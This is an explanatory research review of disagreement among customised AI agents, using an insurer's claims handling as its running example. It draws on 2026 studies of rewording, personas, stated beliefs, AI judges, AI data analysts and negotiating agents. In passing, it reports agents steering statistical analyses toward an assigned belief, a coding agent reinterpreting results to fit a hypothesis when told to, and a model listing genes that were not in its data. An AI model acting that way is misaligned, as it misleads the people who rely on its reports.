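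### Sending live claims to a second agent

To measure that disagreement, the insurer can silently send a random sample of live claims to a second eligible agent. The first agent's decision takes effect, and the second agent's decision goes only into the audit log. This also works when builders choose their own claims, because both agents decide the same claim.

Suppose the insurer sends each of 500 claims to two agents, and they disagree about whether to approve 80 of them, or 16% (95% confidence interval about 13% to 19%). It sends another 500 claims back to a fresh copy of the agent that first decided them, and the decision changes for 6% of them. Half of each disagreement rate is the squared noise. If the insurer has already measured level noise of 6.3 points through random routing, it can now estimate all three components.

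| Source | How the insurer estimates it | Squared noise | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Spread of approval rates, minus chance: 0.063² | 0.004 | 5% |
| Occasion noise | Half the rate at which an agent contradicts itself | 0.030 | 37.5% |
| Pattern noise | What remains | 0.046 | 57.5% |
| System noise | Half the rate at which two agents disagree | 0.080 | 100% |

In this example, making every agent approve exactly 60% of claims without changing anything else would reduce disagreement only from 16% to 15.2%. A company that looked only at approval rates would wrongly conclude that it had fixed the disagreement.

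The second agent should see only the records that the first one had when it started, because a later note could reveal the outcome. Its tools must not send messages or make payments, or the claimant might be paid twice. The insurer should delete the test claim from the agent's memory afterwards. Builders shouldn't know which claims are in the sample, since they might supervise those more carefully.

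The sample can't fully reproduce a conversation. If Ben's agent asks when the leak began and Ana's agent didn't, the second run can't get an answer unless the insurer contacts the claimant again. The insurer can record the question and count it as a different action. It should also decide in advance what to do when the second agent would have paid a claim that the first one refused. Sending such claims to a person would help some claimants, but the insurer should keep both agents' original answers in the audit, because the person's correction would otherwise erase the disagreement being measured.

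## Experiments that repeat or reword an agent's instructions

Suppose Ana and Ben agreed on every rule for settling claims, but each wrote them in their own words. Their agents could still disagree, partly by chance and partly because wording that a builder thought unimportant can affect a model's decisions. Several experiments measure these effects by giving a model the same instructions twice, or two versions with the same meaning. The results indicate how much disagreement to expect before anyone customises an agent on purpose.

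In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked the leading models of the time which side should win in 500 disputes drawn from real cases. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked the identical question again, even with the temperature (the setting that controls random sampling) set to zero.

### Twenty-five AI judges and two wordings

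Companies often grade text with language models, which researchers call AI judges. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 AI judges on 880 items from collections that people had already labelled. Depending on the task, the judge decided whether a statement was true, rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two passages, or picked the better of two responses.

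Each item came with two instructions that differed only in wording. One read "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other "Is the following statement accurate?", and both required a yes or no. The researchers also repeated an instruction unchanged to measure how often the judge gave the same answer, then subtracted this baseline from the agreement between the two wordings. For example, Claude Haiku repeated its coherence rating 99.8% of the time under identical instructions and 79.2% of the time under reworded ones, so rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points.

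| Task | Possible answers | Average agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Preferred response | One of two | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | One of two | 3.4 points |

Models from one company share much of their training, so seven judges from the same company are not independent tests. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show a loss of more than 2 points, their threshold for practical importance, only for coherence and factual accuracy.

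Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to give inconsistent ratings. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most of the ratings that changed moved by only one point on the scale. Agents that set payouts have far more than five possible answers, so an insurer should measure the gap between payouts in dollars instead of counting how often they match exactly.

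The test included no OpenAI models, and nobody independent confirmed that each pair of instructions asked for the same judgment. That check matters because in an earlier version, which the researchers withdrew, the benchmark counted some correct answers as inconsistent. One instruction asked whether a text contained errors, so a judge that answered correctly had to say yes to one wording and no to the other.

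The wording of a case can affect an agent's decision, as can the wording of its instructions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, reworded the questions in three benchmarks and tested four models on them. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For one small model, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. Two claimants who describe the same leak differently might therefore get different payouts even from the same agent.

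### Why the baseline matters

Two of the judges in JudgeSense show why it helps to know how often a judge changes its answer when nothing else has changed.

| Judge, rating coherence | Agreement, identical instructions | Agreement, reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (one of two tests) | 63.0% | 62.8% |

Llama changed about 33% of its ratings when the instructions were reworded and none when they were repeated unchanged. DeepSeek changed about 37% when they were reworded and about as many when they were repeated. Giving everyone the same wording would therefore remove the disagreement among Llama's ratings but do almost nothing for DeepSeek's. Averaging several runs of the same instructions would help with DeepSeek but not with Llama.

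However, the subtraction can make the effect of wording look small. Suppose an agent approves a borderline claim in 40% of runs under one wording and 60% under another. Two runs disagree 48% of the time if they use the same wording and 52% of the time if they use different ones. The change in wording moved the approval rate by 20 points but added only 4 points of disagreement (0.2² = 0.04). For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues left combinations of judge and task with a baseline below 90% out of their averages. An insurer should report the baseline and the disagreement between wordings alongside the difference, because both kinds of variation can affect a claimant.

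The software around the model can matter too. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku again inside an agent harness, which sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, agreement under identical instructions fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and agreement between wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap between these two rates, which measures the effect of rewording, therefore shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though total disagreement between wordings more than doubled. This was one model in one harness, so the numbers may not be typical, but they are a good reason to test custom agents in the software that employees use.

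### When a new wording is also a new rule

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a table of statistical results and asked them to choose the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Each model returned nearly the same list in all ten runs of a prompt. But across two similar prompts, Claude Opus 4.5's lists shared all 20 genes, GPT-5.2's shared 17, and Gemini 3's shared only three. A builder who tested Gemini by repeating only one of the prompts would have missed this difference.

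Riasat calls the prompts semantically equivalent but acknowledges that they may imply different priorities. One prompt has the model use both the size of each gene's effect and the strength of the statistical evidence. The other has it rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. A model that followed both correctly could well return different lists. The prompts would also fail Messing's requirement of a shared rubric.

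Claude's perfect agreement isn't reassuring either, because in another ranking test on the same data it listed 20 genes per run that were not in the table.

The study is therefore weak evidence about wording, but it shows how easily someone can change a rule while seeming only to rephrase it. If Ana writes "consider the photographs and the receipts" and Ben writes "go mainly by the receipts", a manager might read both as the same policy, but they are different policies for a claim with good photographs and no receipts.

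### The same decision from different evidence

Agents that use tools can reach the same decision in different ways. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) had two models handle 100 invented financial cases three times each. In half the cases, the agent decided whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate a suspicious transaction, and in the other half it dealt with errors in financial data.

| What had to match between runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
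|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools used, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Each figure is the average share of runs that gave the most common result for their case. This makes agreement look higher than comparing pairs of runs would. If one of three runs differs from the other two, the score is 67%, but two of the three pairs disagree. A score of 95% for decisions therefore means two runs disagree on roughly 10% of cases.

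In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated the problem to a person each time. Its search for earlier fixes found nothing in one run, but in the other two, a slightly different search term found a record of 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. If those cases had ended differently, only two of the runs would have had that information.

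The lowest figures probably overstate the differences that matter, because they also reflect changes in how the agent phrased its reason for escalating. No independent expert assessed whether the different paths were acceptable. Khatchadourian also tested two smaller models on 50 other cases that always required the same four tools. In every case with usable records, all eight runs followed the same steps and reached the same decision. The fixed procedure may have made the runs more consistent, but the models and cases also differed from the earlier ones.

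Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. In a separate test, two automated checks decided whether to allow, block or review proposed banking actions, and the more consistent check was less accurate. Its verdicts were consistent 98.7% of the time but matched the written rules only 54.5% of the time. The other check's verdicts were consistent 93.1% of the time and matched the rules 82.6% of the time.

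### Experiments that found little variation

In other experiments, small changes to a prompt had almost no effect. In one test from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), a model chose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. The researchers calculated the interest rate that best fitted each model's choices, and repeated the test with 36 different names for the user. Differences between the six models tested explained 97.9% of the variance in these rates. The user's name explained 0.31%, which was not statistically significant.

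A user's name has no bearing on whether to take money now or later, so changing it was a very mild test. Each interest rate also summarises hundreds of choices, which averages out most of the variation in single answers. The 97.9% figure partly reflects how much the six models differed. Custom agents built on one base model don't have that source of variation, so an insurer can't use the figure to predict how much its agents will disagree.

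*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 137 physicians who had answered the same survey in 2017. The survey asked respondents to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to discuss each of about a dozen preventive services, such as cancer screening or advice on diet. Each model answered as 137 imaginary physicians whose age, sex, experience and type of practice followed the original group's distributions.

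| Patient and time available | Models: median standard deviation | Physicians: median standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1, 40-minute visit | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Patient 1, 5 minutes for prevention | 0.55 | 1.39 |
| Patient 2, 40-minute visit | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Patient 2, 5 minutes for prevention | 0.53 | 1.33 |

The physicians' ratings were about two to two and a half times as spread out as the models'. Formatting the models' instructions as a paragraph, bullet points or a mixture of the two made little difference.

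But each standard deviation covers only one model playing many doctors, so it leaves out differences between models, which could be large. With five minutes for the first patient, 62 of the 137 real physicians gave advice on diet a high priority. GPT-5-mini did so for 41 of the 137 doctors it played, and three other models never did. For the lifestyle services that physicians disagreed on most, 38% of physicians but only 9% of simulated doctors chose a high priority. The simulated doctors varied less partly because so few of them gave these services a high priority.

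In two other comparisons, AI models also agreed with each other more than professionals did. According to *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), pairs of models chose the same action in 60% to 92% of 50 clinical cases, compared with 38% to 82% for pairs of physicians. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners disagreed about how to grade Thai bar exam answers where the regulations gave no guidance. Nearly all of the 26 AI judges followed the majority's reading, and none followed the minority's. Agreement like this helps consistency, but it doesn't show that the minority was wrong.

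### Why the results differ

The mix of cases is part of the explanation. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested neutral rewordings on clear and borderline items. Claude Opus changed its answer on 33% of the borderline items and 5% of the clear ones, while GPT-4o changed its answer on 44% and 7%, respectively. GPT-4o had seemed nearly stable under a different method of rewording, so testing with a single method can miss this instability.

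The results also depend on the model. In JudgeSense, among judges with a baseline of at least 90%, the loss on coherence ranged from 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33 points for Llama 3 8B. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

Studies also differ in the outcomes they measure. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable change in four models' average behaviour across 262 reworded prompts. This result is compatible with the changed verdicts in JudgeSense, because individual decisions can change in opposite directions and leave the average the same. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), three rewordings of a prompt reproduced 84% to 89% of a model's original yes-or-no labels for 1,000 work tasks. On a graded scale, 96% to 98% of the labels stayed within one step of the original.

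A broad description of an agent's behaviour can also hide large changes. *Read and Ignore* (2026) classifies agents by what they typically do, and each model stayed in its class under every rewording. Yet one small model reported needing an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. The effect of the prompt also depended on the outcome measured in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, where prompts explained only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas but far more of the variance in originality.

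### A floor for noise among custom agents

Rewording experiments roughly estimate the minimum noise among custom agents, the disagreement that would remain if every builder intended the same rules. In JudgeSense, the median judge gave different answers to the two wordings on about 10% of the true-or-false items and 24% of the coherence ratings, including the variation between runs. These percentages don't apply to insurance claims, but an insurer can measure its own minimum.

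Such an experiment would use several agents. Someone would reword each agent's instructions without changing any rule, then run every version twice on the same claims. Suppose the insurer's original agents disagree with one another on 16% of claims, reworded copies of the same agent disagree on 9%, and repeated runs of the same version disagree on 6%. Then about 6 of the 16 percentage points come from variation between runs, 3 from wording, and 7 from differences in rules, documents, tools and memory. Giving all the agents the same rules could remove some of those 7 points but would leave most of the other 9.

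The floor depends on how clear the instructions are. A precise rule, such as a fixed limit for accepting photographs, can make a borderline claim easy to decide and reduce all three figures. Agents with vague instructions may have a higher floor than the agents that replace them.

Experiments that only reword instructions don't measure the effect of differences in substance, such as when builders give their agents different roles or beliefs about claimants. These differences can affect decisions much more than wording does. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), changing the recorded outcomes of three attached cases from refusal to approval raised one model's approval rate by 39 points. If Ana attaches three claims that the company paid and Ben attaches three that it refused, their agents could disagree far more often than they would if only their wording differed.

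## Experiments that change an agent's role or stated beliefs

Suppose Ana's instructions describe her agent as a generous claims handler and Ben's describe his as a suspicious one. These descriptions could change what a claimant gets, even though the terms of the policy stay the same. Several experiments from 2026 test this by giving agents opposite characters or beliefs and keeping the case the same. A hospital couldn't do this with people, because a department that had discussed a patient under one chair would remember that meeting when it discussed the same patient under another.

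### Four chairs for the same patients

In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department in which seven AI agents considered 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition where wear in the neck squeezes the spinal cord. A resident presented each patient, a radiologist reported the scans, and three other specialists assessed the risks. The researchers generated these statements once and replayed them word for word in every run. A deputy then set out options, the rehabilitation physician replied, and the chair alone decided whether to operate now, order more tests first, treat without surgery or postpone the decision.

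Only the instructions for the chair and the deputy changed. The neutral chair could run the meeting as it saw fit. The consultative chair had to ask junior colleagues for opinions and revise its plan where an objection had merit. The autocratic chair had to rule quickly and dismiss objections. The avoidant chair had to magnify risks, seek more evidence and prefer not to operate. The deputy's instructions described the chair and how to behave in front of it, so the results show the combined effect of both agents' instructions. Each chair decided each case three times.

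| Chair | Operate now | More tests first | Surgery planned eventually | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57% | 42% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 52% | 48% | 100% | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Autocratic | 93% | 7% | 100% | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 2% | 95% | 88% | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

The autocratic chair decides to operate now in 56 of 60 runs (93%), and the avoidant chair does so in only 1 of 60 (2%). If we pair each autocratic run with an avoidant run on the same patient, at most one pair can agree on operating now. The two chairs must therefore disagree in at least 55 of the 60 pairs (92%), however we pair the runs.

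The counts that Bai and colleagues publish for each case also let us calculate how often each pair of chairs actually disagrees. The table below shows how often two runs on the same patient differ on whether to operate now. Where a chair is paired with itself, the figure is how often its repeated runs disagree with each other.

| | Neutral | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
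| Neutral | 33% | 37% | 37% | 55% |
| Consultative | | 40% | 45% | 52% |
| Autocratic | | | 10% | 92% |
| Avoidant | | | | 3% |

The two most stable chairs disagree with each other the most, almost entirely because one is far more willing to operate than the other. This difference in level accounts for 84 of the 92 percentage points of disagreement (0.917² = 0.84).

### Why most rulings still planned surgery

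The chairs disagreed mainly about when to operate. The avoidant chair was instructed to prefer treatment without surgery, but chose it in only two of 60 runs. It usually ordered more tests and recorded that they would lead to an operation.

The choice of cases probably explains much of this. In the published reports, 19 of the 20 patients eventually had surgery, so the evidence usually favored surgery and left its timing more open. The neutral chair already planned surgery in every ruling, so the autocratic chair could only bring it forward. The figures may also make the plans look more settled than they were. If a chair ordered a scan and said it would operate only if the scan showed instability, the researchers counted whichever outcome the chair had recorded as its plan. The avoidant chair judged surgery to be medically justified in 53% of runs, compared with 93% for the neutral chair.

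An insurer could easily overlook a similar disagreement. Ana's agent might pay for a damaged floor today, while Ben's asks for a surveyor's report and pays the same amount six weeks later. An audit that recorded only the final payout would count these as the same decision.

### Why agreement rose but kappa did not

The autocratic and avoidant chairs gave the same ruling in all three runs for 85% and 90% of patients, respectively, compared with 50% for the neutral chair. Most of the agreement for the autocratic and avoidant chairs would have occurred even if they had ignored the patients. If a chair randomly chooses surgery in 93% of runs and tests in the other 7%, all three runs will match about 81% of the time (0.933³ + 0.067³). The autocratic chair's agreement was only 4 points above this level, while the neutral chair's was 25 points above its own chance level.

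Kappa adjusts for these lopsided rulings, so it did not rise. With only 20 cases, the kappa estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the neutral chair runs from 0.02 to 0.58. Bai and colleagues therefore treat the comparison with chance as the more direct evidence.

The autocratic persona did reduce occasion noise, so a patient who always faced the autocratic chair would get a more predictable decision than one who always faced the neutral chair. The researchers describe this as trading noise for bias, because the persona made decisions predictable by pushing nearly all of them to one side. That description fits a hospital with one chair, but in a company where many builders choose different roles, the agents' biases differ from one another, which adds to level noise.

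### Opposite beliefs and the same data

A role tells an agent how to behave, while a belief may affect it less directly, by changing which evidence it looks for and which result it trusts. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* with agents that analysed data. One question was whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. For half the agents, the instructions described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and for the other half, one who wanted much looser laws. Each description also said that the existing evidence generally favoured the scientist's side. All the instructions required rigorous analysis but did not specify a result to reach.

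The researchers did the same for coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. They assigned 20 agents to each of two beliefs on each of the four questions and collected 160 analyses. A separate AI reviewer passed 137 of them (86%) as free of major methodological errors. Even among these, the answers to all four questions leaned towards the agents' assigned beliefs.

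For immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey and stated their own views. Each analysis estimated how support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration human teams were 2.8 percentage points apart. The two groups of agents were about 2.0 points apart, or 72% of the human gap. The agents were further apart than the people on the z-statistic, which divides an estimate by its standard error to show how strong the evidence looks. It differed by 5.7 between the groups of agents and by 0.6 between the groups of human teams.

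The two groups of agents might have differed because the data contained two real patterns and each group found one. To test this, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still differed by 0.8 points, about two-fifths of the original gap. Because the shuffled data contained no real relationship, this difference had to come from the agents' choices.

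### Exploration and selection

Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with its earlier results in view, then chose one of the 100 as its answer. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap grew as they tried different kinds of model. It widened again at the end, because the model an agent chose usually gave a result closer to its belief than the average result of its last round. Miao and colleagues call the first step exploration and the second selection.

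While exploring, one agent on each side noted that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and planned to control for them. Both responses are reasonable, but only the pro-immigration agent went on to look for a different answer.

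The measure of immigration mattered most. Models tended to give negative results when they used the number of foreign-born residents and positive results when they used recent arrivals. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using recent arrivals. But a similar gap in results remained when the researchers told every agent which measures of immigration and welfare support to use.

Claims agents could differ in exploration, meaning which evidence they look up, and in what they decide from the same evidence. Ben's agent might look up the age of the floor while Ana's looks up the current price of tiles. If both then had the same two defensible repair estimates, Ana's might pay the higher and Ben's the lower. Giving the agents the same evidence would remove the first difference but not the second.

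### Telling an agent what to believe or what to find

A stated belief had less effect in two other studies. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, using four models. With one dataset, the analysts tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The instructions ranged from a warning that the hypothesis was probably false to an order to produce the most favorable evidence possible. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Most of that difference came from telling the analysts to search for support, and analysts that only expected the hypothesis to be true or false differed modestly.

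In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration survey as Miao and colleagues and found that a stated belief had no detectable effect on the agents' estimates. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each with neutral instructions, then repeated the runs with an opening line describing a researcher who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Both agents' average estimates moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief.

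Differences in study design may explain why the two results on immigration seem to conflict. Miao and colleagues compared agents given opposite beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents given one belief with agents given none, which should produce a smaller gap. Miao and colleagues also reminded the agents of their perspective in every round and measured the one result that each agent selected. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the results in a run, which removes most of the effect of selection. They also required their agents to write a plan before analysing anything and told them not to tune the results. The studies used different versions of the AI models too, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

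Alizadeh and colleagues saw a very different effect when they explicitly told the agents to select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's conclusions supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, while Codex's rose only from three to five. Claude Code's estimates changed little. Most of the change was in how it interpreted them, which a manager who checked only its calculations would have missed.

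Alizadeh and colleagues connect the change to plans that left out a rule for what would count as support. This appears to be at most part of the explanation. By their own counts, eight Claude Code runs kept such a rule under the new instruction, and at least six of those also ended in support. None of the 11 runs with a rule did under neutral instructions.

### Do agents disagree as much as human teams?

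Alizadeh and colleagues compared their 40 neutral runs with a random sample of 20 human teams to test whether agents that share a base model use much the same method and so disagree less than people do.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates produced | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Typical overlap in method between two analyses (1 = identical) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Estimates significantly below zero | 22% | 19% | 23% |
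| Estimates significantly above zero | 19% | 4% | 16% |

Claude Code's methods were as varied as those of the human teams, while Codex's were more alike. Claude Code's answers were less varied than its methods might suggest. It rarely found a significant positive effect, whereas the human teams found significant positive and negative effects about equally often. Both agents also used a narrower choice of countries than the human teams.

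In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same records of trading in a large US stock fund and assigned them no beliefs. The agents still disagreed, sometimes about the direction of a trend. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found it grew by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it shrank by about 4.6%. Agents that made the same choice got nearly identical results.

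The agents used a narrower range of methods than people did. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study with similar questions calculated relative changes. The agents' instructions may have encouraged trend lines by asking for an average change per year. Some of the variety also came from using two AI models, which custom agents built on one base model would not have. For example, to measure market efficiency, every agent on Claude Opus chose one kind of statistic and 87% of those on Claude Sonnet chose another.

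### Would employees write instructions this extreme?

These personas probably exaggerate the disagreement between typical colleagues. The researchers designed them as opposites, but employees of one insurer share a manual, a manager and much of their training. Few employees would tell an agent to dismiss objections or to shift responsibility onto the customer. The milder roles in the surgery experiment had much less effect. The neutral and consultative chairs disagreed with each other on 37% of decisions, about as often as each disagreed with itself (33% and 40%).

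A few extreme agents would also raise the average disagreement only slightly. Suppose ten chairs, eight neutral, one autocratic and one avoidant, share a department's patients. Two chairs picked at random would disagree on 39% of decisions, compared with 33% if all ten were neutral. Patients assigned to one of the extreme chairs would still face a very different chance of immediate surgery. That difference would be visible in each chair's own rate of choosing immediate surgery, but not in the average disagreement.

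Instructions don't have to be extreme to change decisions. Bai and colleagues also wrote versions that described only the chair's character, with no words about surgery, tests or families. The autocratic chair disliked disagreement and trusted its own experience, while the avoidant chair was anxious about blame. The autocratic chair operated in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%, so they would still disagree on at least 62.5% of matched decisions. Measured against the neutral chair, the autocratic description kept 57% of the original instructions' effect, and the avoidant description kept 76%.

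The explicit rules had larger effects, and employees who build agents often write explicit rules. An instruction such as "Settle small claims quickly" is closer to an order than to a description of character. Real builders also attach different documents and examples, which these experiments held fixed. The personas show how much instructions can change an agent's decisions, but measuring how much colleagues' agents usually differ requires instructions written by ordinary users.

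### Why checking one agent is not enough

Running an agent repeatedly measures only its occasion noise. The autocratic and avoidant chairs would look like the most dependable agents in the department by that test, although they almost always disagree with each other.

Reading an agent's work has a similar limit. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, reviewers saw a summary of one analysis and judged whether it contained an error serious enough to make the result untrustworthy. Three people with advanced statistical training reviewed each of 40 analyses, and at least two passed 31 of them (78%). The human reviewers agreed only weakly, so a pass is not strong evidence of quality. Even a perfect reviewer should pass two defensible analyses that reach opposite conclusions, because the task is to find errors in an analysis, not to compare it with others.

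A reviewer who sees all of an agent's work can catch more. The AI auditor in Bertran and colleagues' study read the full record of each run, including the code and abandoned attempts. It rejected more than half of the runs in which agents had orders to search for support and about 22% of the others. These rejections narrowed the gap between the personas but did not close it. A full record helps more when an agent has broken a rule of good practice than when it has made several reasonable choices that all lean the same way.

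Gao and Xiao had AI reviewers comment on each agent's report. In response, 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, but the spread of their results hardly changed. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports had a larger effect, but mostly because they copied those reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

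One patient in the surgery experiment shows how both checks can fail together. A 75-year-old man had increasing trouble walking. His spinal cord was compressed at the neck, but brain scans also suggested hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that can cause the same symptoms. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation in all three runs and never mentioned the hydrocephalus in its rulings. A reviewer would have seen a clear plan that never changed and that matched what the man's real surgeons did first. His walking kept getting worse over the following year, and doctors then put in a shunt to drain the fluid. That doesn't prove that operating first was wrong, but the reviewer could not have learned from the three rulings that the neutral chair, with the same evidence, had chosen surgery once, more tests once and treatment without surgery once.

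## Experiments in which people write their own agents' instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write their own instructions for AI agents that would buy and sell a used car for them. Participants earned more if their agents struck better deals, so everyone had the same goal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, describe the design as holding the model fixed and varying the people writing the prompts.

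### One used car and many authors

Each participant wrote instructions for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiating over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their instructions. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal at any price in between gave the two sides $4,000 to divide, and without a deal neither gained anything. The bonus was the participant's average gain in the two roles, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents bought at $19,500 and sold at $20,500 would gain $2,500 in each role and receive $2.50.

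A good price in a single negotiation may reflect a weak counterpart rather than good instructions. Imas and colleagues therefore paired each agent with several counterparts, and each counterpart with several agents, much as an insurer's audit gives several agents the same claims. The results still differed systematically depending on who had written the agents' instructions.

For comparison, people also negotiated with one another in real time, each as either buyer or seller. Results varied at least as much among the agents as among the people. On the podcast Justified Posteriors, Alex Imas attributed this to a social norm that people tend to follow of splitting the difference, which agents did only if instructed to. Claims handlers may also have unwritten customs, such as never arguing over items under $50, that an agent may not follow unless its builder writes them down.

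### How much of the result followed the author

Identical prompts can still produce different prices, so Imas and colleagues tested whether the model's randomness could explain all the variation in outcomes, and found that it could not. Differences in the prompts' text, measured with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), explained 63% of the variation. The measured characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts, such as demographics and personality, explained about 16.9%.

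These two percentages overlap, so they shouldn't be added. The agents had no information about their authors, so an author's personality could affect the price only through the instructions. The gap between the percentages also suggests that an insurer couldn't find its unusual agents by studying the backgrounds of the people who built them. A demographic effect may even reverse between people and their agents. According to *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, men's and women's results differed in both kinds of negotiation, but in opposite directions.

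The 63% depends on the range of prompts and opponents in the experiment, so it is not an estimate of noise in a company. It would also be too high if the calculation partly fitted chance patterns, which happens easily with long lists of numbers. Imas presents the study as an "existence proof" that differences between the people who write instructions can carry over into their agents' results, and agrees that specialised bargaining agents could remove much of the effect.

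### Machine fluency

Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean a person's ability to get an agent to pursue their aim. Two people may both want the highest price, but one person's instructions achieve it while the other's make the agent reject good offers. They found that fluency varied considerably between people and that the characteristics of the person writing the instructions partly predicted it.

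Many people find it hard to describe what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants wrote prompts for an agent that would choose between risky options for them. The researchers compared how well these prompts and a record of each person's past choices conveyed that person's preferences. The choices did better for about half the participants, the prompts did better for a quarter, and the two worked equally well for the rest.

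Differences in fluency could make agents disagree even if their builders agree about policy. Let bᵢ be the payout that builder i intends for a claim, and fᵢ the amount by which the agent departs from it. The agent pays bᵢ + fᵢ, so:

variance of payouts = variance of b + variance of f + 2 × covariance of b and f

Suppose the intended payouts have a standard deviation of $600, and the agents' departures from them have a standard deviation of $800 and are unrelated to what the builders intended. The actual payouts then have a standard deviation of √(600² + 800²) = $1,000. If all the builders intended the same payout, the standard deviation would fall only to $800.

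The covariance can also be negative. If every agent pays an amount halfway between its builder's intention and the base model's default amount, the standard deviation falls to $300. The agents would then agree with each other more than their builders do, but most would pay the wrong amount by their builders' standards.

Something like this may have happened in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), where participants helped design agents that would answer for them. The agents' answers were more alike than the participants' own, and matched them best in scenarios where the participants mostly agreed. Most of the scenarios were unfamiliar to the participants, so what they had told their agents may have been of little use there. In the car experiment, by contrast, people wrote instructions for the exact task. Letting employees build their own agents could therefore increase or reduce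 disagreement, depending partly on how much their instructions cover.

A builder may also deliberately tell an agent to act differently from how they act themselves. Imas described a study, still running at the time of the podcast, in which people gave agents the preferences they aspired to instead of the ones they showed in their own choices. For example, Ben might tell his agent to check every receipt even though he skips some when he is busy.

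### Anthropic's office market

Instructions seemed to matter much less in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had AI agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to set each agent's instructions, and the agents then traded without human help.

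The company ran four copies of the market, and employees carried out the deals from one of them. In that copy, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other copies, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

Anthropic had Claude identify the employees who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. The intervals below are approximate and were calculated from the estimates and p-values that Anthropic published.

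| Comparison | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller: chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | −8 to +18 points |
| Aggressive seller: price, given the asking price | +$0.95 | −$0.75 to +$2.65 |
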